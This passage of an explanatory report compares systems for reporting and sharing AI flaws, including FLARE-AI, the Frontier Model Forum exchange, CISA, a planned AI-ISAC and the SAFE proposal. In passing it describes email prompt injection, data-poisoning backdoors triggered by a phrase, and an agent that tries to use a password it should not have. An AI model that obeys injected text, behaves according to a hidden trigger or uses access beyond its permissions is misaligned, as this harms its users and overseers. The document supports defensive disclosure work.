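| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 (53) | No | Yes | No |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 (28–45) | No | Yes | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 (23–29) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 6 (17–30) | Yes | Yes | No |

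The two public databases do not coordinate with anyone, so a developer may never hear about a flaw that a researcher has reported to one of them. MITRE and CISA coordinate but offer no way to publish a flaw. CERT/CC coordinates and publishes, which makes it the best existing choice for the email flaw, although it had to contact each developer separately about the jailbreaks it published in 2025.

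FLARE-AI takes the reporter through eight steps, from classifying the problem to sending the report. The form uses the answers from the first step to skip later questions that don't apply. It produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download the report and handle disclosure alone, in which case FLARE-AI neither stores nor sends it. Alternatively, the reporter can use FLARE-AI to send it to several developers, coordinators and databases in a single submission.

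The email researcher could use this form to send the same details to the model's developer, the company that sells the assistant, and CERT/CC at the same time. Longpre and colleagues developed the form with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT, MITRE, the AI Incident Database and others, and the routing partners in their paper had committed to taking part. Some of Longpre's co-authors work for organisations that receive such reports, so the form is more likely to ask for what recipients need.

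FLARE-AI standardises and delivers reports, but each recipient still has to decide whether a flaw is real, what to do about it, and whether several researchers have reported the same one. An earlier paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), called for a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would be much closer to a clearinghouse because this central organisation would sort reports as well as pass them to everyone affected.

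#### How Longpre and colleagues tested it

Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and others came from incident databases, bug bounty platforms and coordination bodies such as CISA. The experts tried early versions and answered written questions. Security researchers and red teamers, who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, also used the form to report real flaws they had already found.

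Experts who report flaws asked for a short form, while those who receive reports asked for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Child-safety specialists warned that a reporter might attach illegal images of child abuse as evidence. FLARE-AI gives guidance on this, but only one of the 12 existing forms does the same.

This kind of test can show that experienced researchers can use the form, but not that developers will fix flaws faster. For people who already know whom to contact, getting flaws fixed is the bigger problem. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes the experience of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. Developers listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how serious its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not promise to act.

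Gleave also writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google has a reporting programme, but it sends reports of forbidden content to other channels. A researcher whose jailbreak works on eight services could therefore find no obvious way to report it to most of the developers.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private exchange

Leading developers can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

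- flaws in advanced models, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats to the models, such as suspected attackers and the methods they use
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack

The last of these is not a flaw in the usual sense, because a model that is very good at chemistry may be working as its developer intended. But other developers may want to know what it can do before they release a similar model.

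The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. If Anthropic shared a jailbreak, Google could test its own model against it, generate training examples to fix the weakness, or improve its monitoring, but could not use the information to improve its products in other ways. This partly addresses companies' fear of giving secrets to rivals. The limits would be hard to enforce, because nobody outside Google can see exactly what goes into its training.

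The exchange covers the dangerous-science prompts that the 2015 Act probably does not protect, so its members have to rely on their agreement and on the Forum's arrangements for complying with antitrust law. Some lawyers may not consider that enough. In testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June, the Forum's director, Meserole, called for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they give the government could become public (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026).

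#### Has it worked?

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum has used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

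The published evidence shows that the exchange operates, but neither document reports how many flaws the members shared, how many led to a fix, or how long the fixes took. Keeping a working jailbreak secret is reasonable, but publishing totals would not help an attacker.

The Forum's membership is also narrow. The jailbreaks CERT/CC reported in 2025 also involved DeepSeek and X, which are not members, so a warning shared only through the Forum's exchange would not have reached them. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies, and in May it was still working on this.

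In November the Forum proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the rating is based on what the jailbreak adds to a user's capabilities, its scope, and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria suit jailbreaks better than those of CVSS, because the danger usually lies in what the user can do with the answer. The rating could also narrow the disputes that Gleave describes, provided that developers accept ratings from outside researchers instead of insisting on their own.

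### What CISA offers

In January 2025 CISA published an AI playbook for members of its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the agency works with companies and foreign partners to plan for and respond to attacks. The playbook explains how members can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which protections apply, and what CISA does with the information. CISA urges members to add these steps to their own incident response plans.

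The playbook sets out a procedure but does not create a new collection of flaws. Its value depends on whether companies choose to follow it and whether CISA, which has since lost staff, can act on what they send. CISA's general incident form also requires more details than any other in the comparison by Longpre and colleagues. That may be reasonable for a company reporting a break-in, but it would probably discourage a researcher reporting a strange result from a chatbot.

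The Frontier Model Forum's May paper points to another difficulty. It distinguishes voluntary sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a particular event. A company would have a reason to stay silent if its voluntary warning could trigger a legal duty to file a report. The Forum represents companies that would have to file those reports, so it has an interest in keeping the duties narrow. Still, the risk is real for model flaws, because developers often can't tell early on whether an odd result is harmless or the start of something serious.

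### An AI-ISAC on paper

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. It would probably help AI companies warn each other about attacks and about vulnerabilities in their models, and brief the government on both.

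On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, who leads CISA's cybersecurity division, said the administration was making progress on an AI information-sharing center, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. But the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" with several options, and he knew of no launch date. Andersen did not want to duplicate what private companies already had, and he wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel the need to create a parallel group later.

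The government's centre does not seem to have launched publicly. A private body has used the same name since October 2025. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) advertised a free webinar that month, with former Homeland Security officials among the speakers. This body is almost certainly not the government's centre, because Andersen was still describing a draft memo more than three months later.

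The government has worked on related problems. Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. On 12 November a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI (EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026)). Neither effort gives a company a place to report that its own AI assistant follows instructions from strangers.

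#### Who should belong to it?

Under the Action Plan, the centre would promote sharing "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". On a narrow reading, the centre's main members would be organisations that use AI, such as banks, hospitals and power companies. But Andersen spoke of supporting the AI industry.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want the centre to connect the leading AI developers with national security agencies. Their paper is about backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model seems normal until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then might write insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They conclude that a small number of documents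 may be enough for a model of any size, although the experiment did not test models with more than 13 billion parameters.

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign government is placing such documents in public code repositories. A model's developer can search its training data and remove the documents, but a bank that only uses the model can do little with the warning. If the information is classified, the agency may also be willing to share it with a few developers but not with thousands of hospitals and water companies.

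A centre needs a wider membership to deal with attacks like the hidden line in an email. The developer may need months to make its model more resistant, but a bank or hospital using the model can limit the damage the same day by requiring approval for outgoing messages. The centre would still need developers, who were the people able to deal with the poisoned documents. It could serve both groups by sending them different information, much as Athena plans to match each flaw to the partners able to block it.

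Others doubt that a new centre is necessary. IT-ISAC, the ISAC for information technology companies, responded to the Action Plan with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which welcomed the attention to sharing but favoured using the existing centres. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. Both run a channel that a new centre might compete with. Their argument works well for warning banks, which already have FS-ISAC, but less well for developers outside the Frontier Model Forum, who have no comparable group to join.

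### SAFE, a proposal from industry

On 4 August 2026, six months after Andersen's remarks, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft proposal for a parallel industry group, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). NVIDIA assembled the alliance, which includes more than 120 technology organisations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited public comments on the draft.

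The proposed SAFE initiative would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, connects the proposal with recent tests in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real targets. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that such cases leave "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent's failed attempts to get past a restriction never make the news.

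The draft sets several deadlines. After an incident, a member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, tell customers within 72 hours if there was a credible exposure of their data. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the rest of the timetable:

| Deadline | What the member would do |
| --- | --- |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
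| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on what it has done to fix the problem |

The member would also preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's actions, the tools it used and the permissions it had. That is roughly what another company would need to reproduce the failure. The member would have to report the failure even if the agent had believed it was in a simulation.

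Suppose an agent that pays invoices finds a password it should not have and tries to use it, but the bank's system blocks it. The bank would have nothing to put in a CVE record, and since nobody lost money, it would have little reason to tell anyone. Under SAFE it might report the attempt as a near miss. If four other members reported something similar, the exchange could publish a test for the behaviour and a recommended setting that stops agents from accessing passwords.

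Such tests, along with detection rules and secure configurations, are the closest equivalent to Lightwell's patches that anyone has proposed for model flaws. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could publish them for wider use. Under the draft, SAFE would also have independent governance so that no single vendor controls the findings, which matters because a chipmaker assembled the group. But SAFE is meant for incidents and near misses in real use, so the email researcher, who has only demonstrated a weakness, would still have to go to the developer or CERT/CC.

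The deadlines may be hard to keep. The Frontier Model Forum had warned in May against timetables that assume a company already knows the cause of an incident. A company can describe what an agent did within four business days, but explaining why can take far longer. A public report after 30 days could contain a wrong explanation that other companies then act on.

### How much priority should sharing get?

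In the field-wide agenda by Gekker and colleagues, information sharing ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, which gives some idea of where specialists would spend money. The team interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society, then refined the results at a workshop with experts from several sectors. Participants ranked possible projects separately on the two measures, and specialists wrote a detailed section on each priority.

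Only a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked higher in importance. The most cost-effective project was an online collection of trusted security tools and guidance. The two rankings differ because a collection of guidance is fairly cheap to put together, whereas the agenda proposes "dedicated, trusted systems" that connect AI companies, other industries and government.

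The paper discloses conflicts of interest that affect some rankings more than others. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests of AI models and whose researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Standards for such tests ranked second in cost-effectiveness, four places above information sharing. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND, where several of the authors work, asked independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured anyone's business.

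The disclosure does not link information sharing to Irregular's services, so there is less reason to doubt its high rank in importance than its position below security testing. But the rankings are the opinions of a little over 20 people, and some contributors came from the AI companies and government bodies that would exchange the information. The rankings can show that potential members want a sharing system, but not how many flaws those members would report to it.
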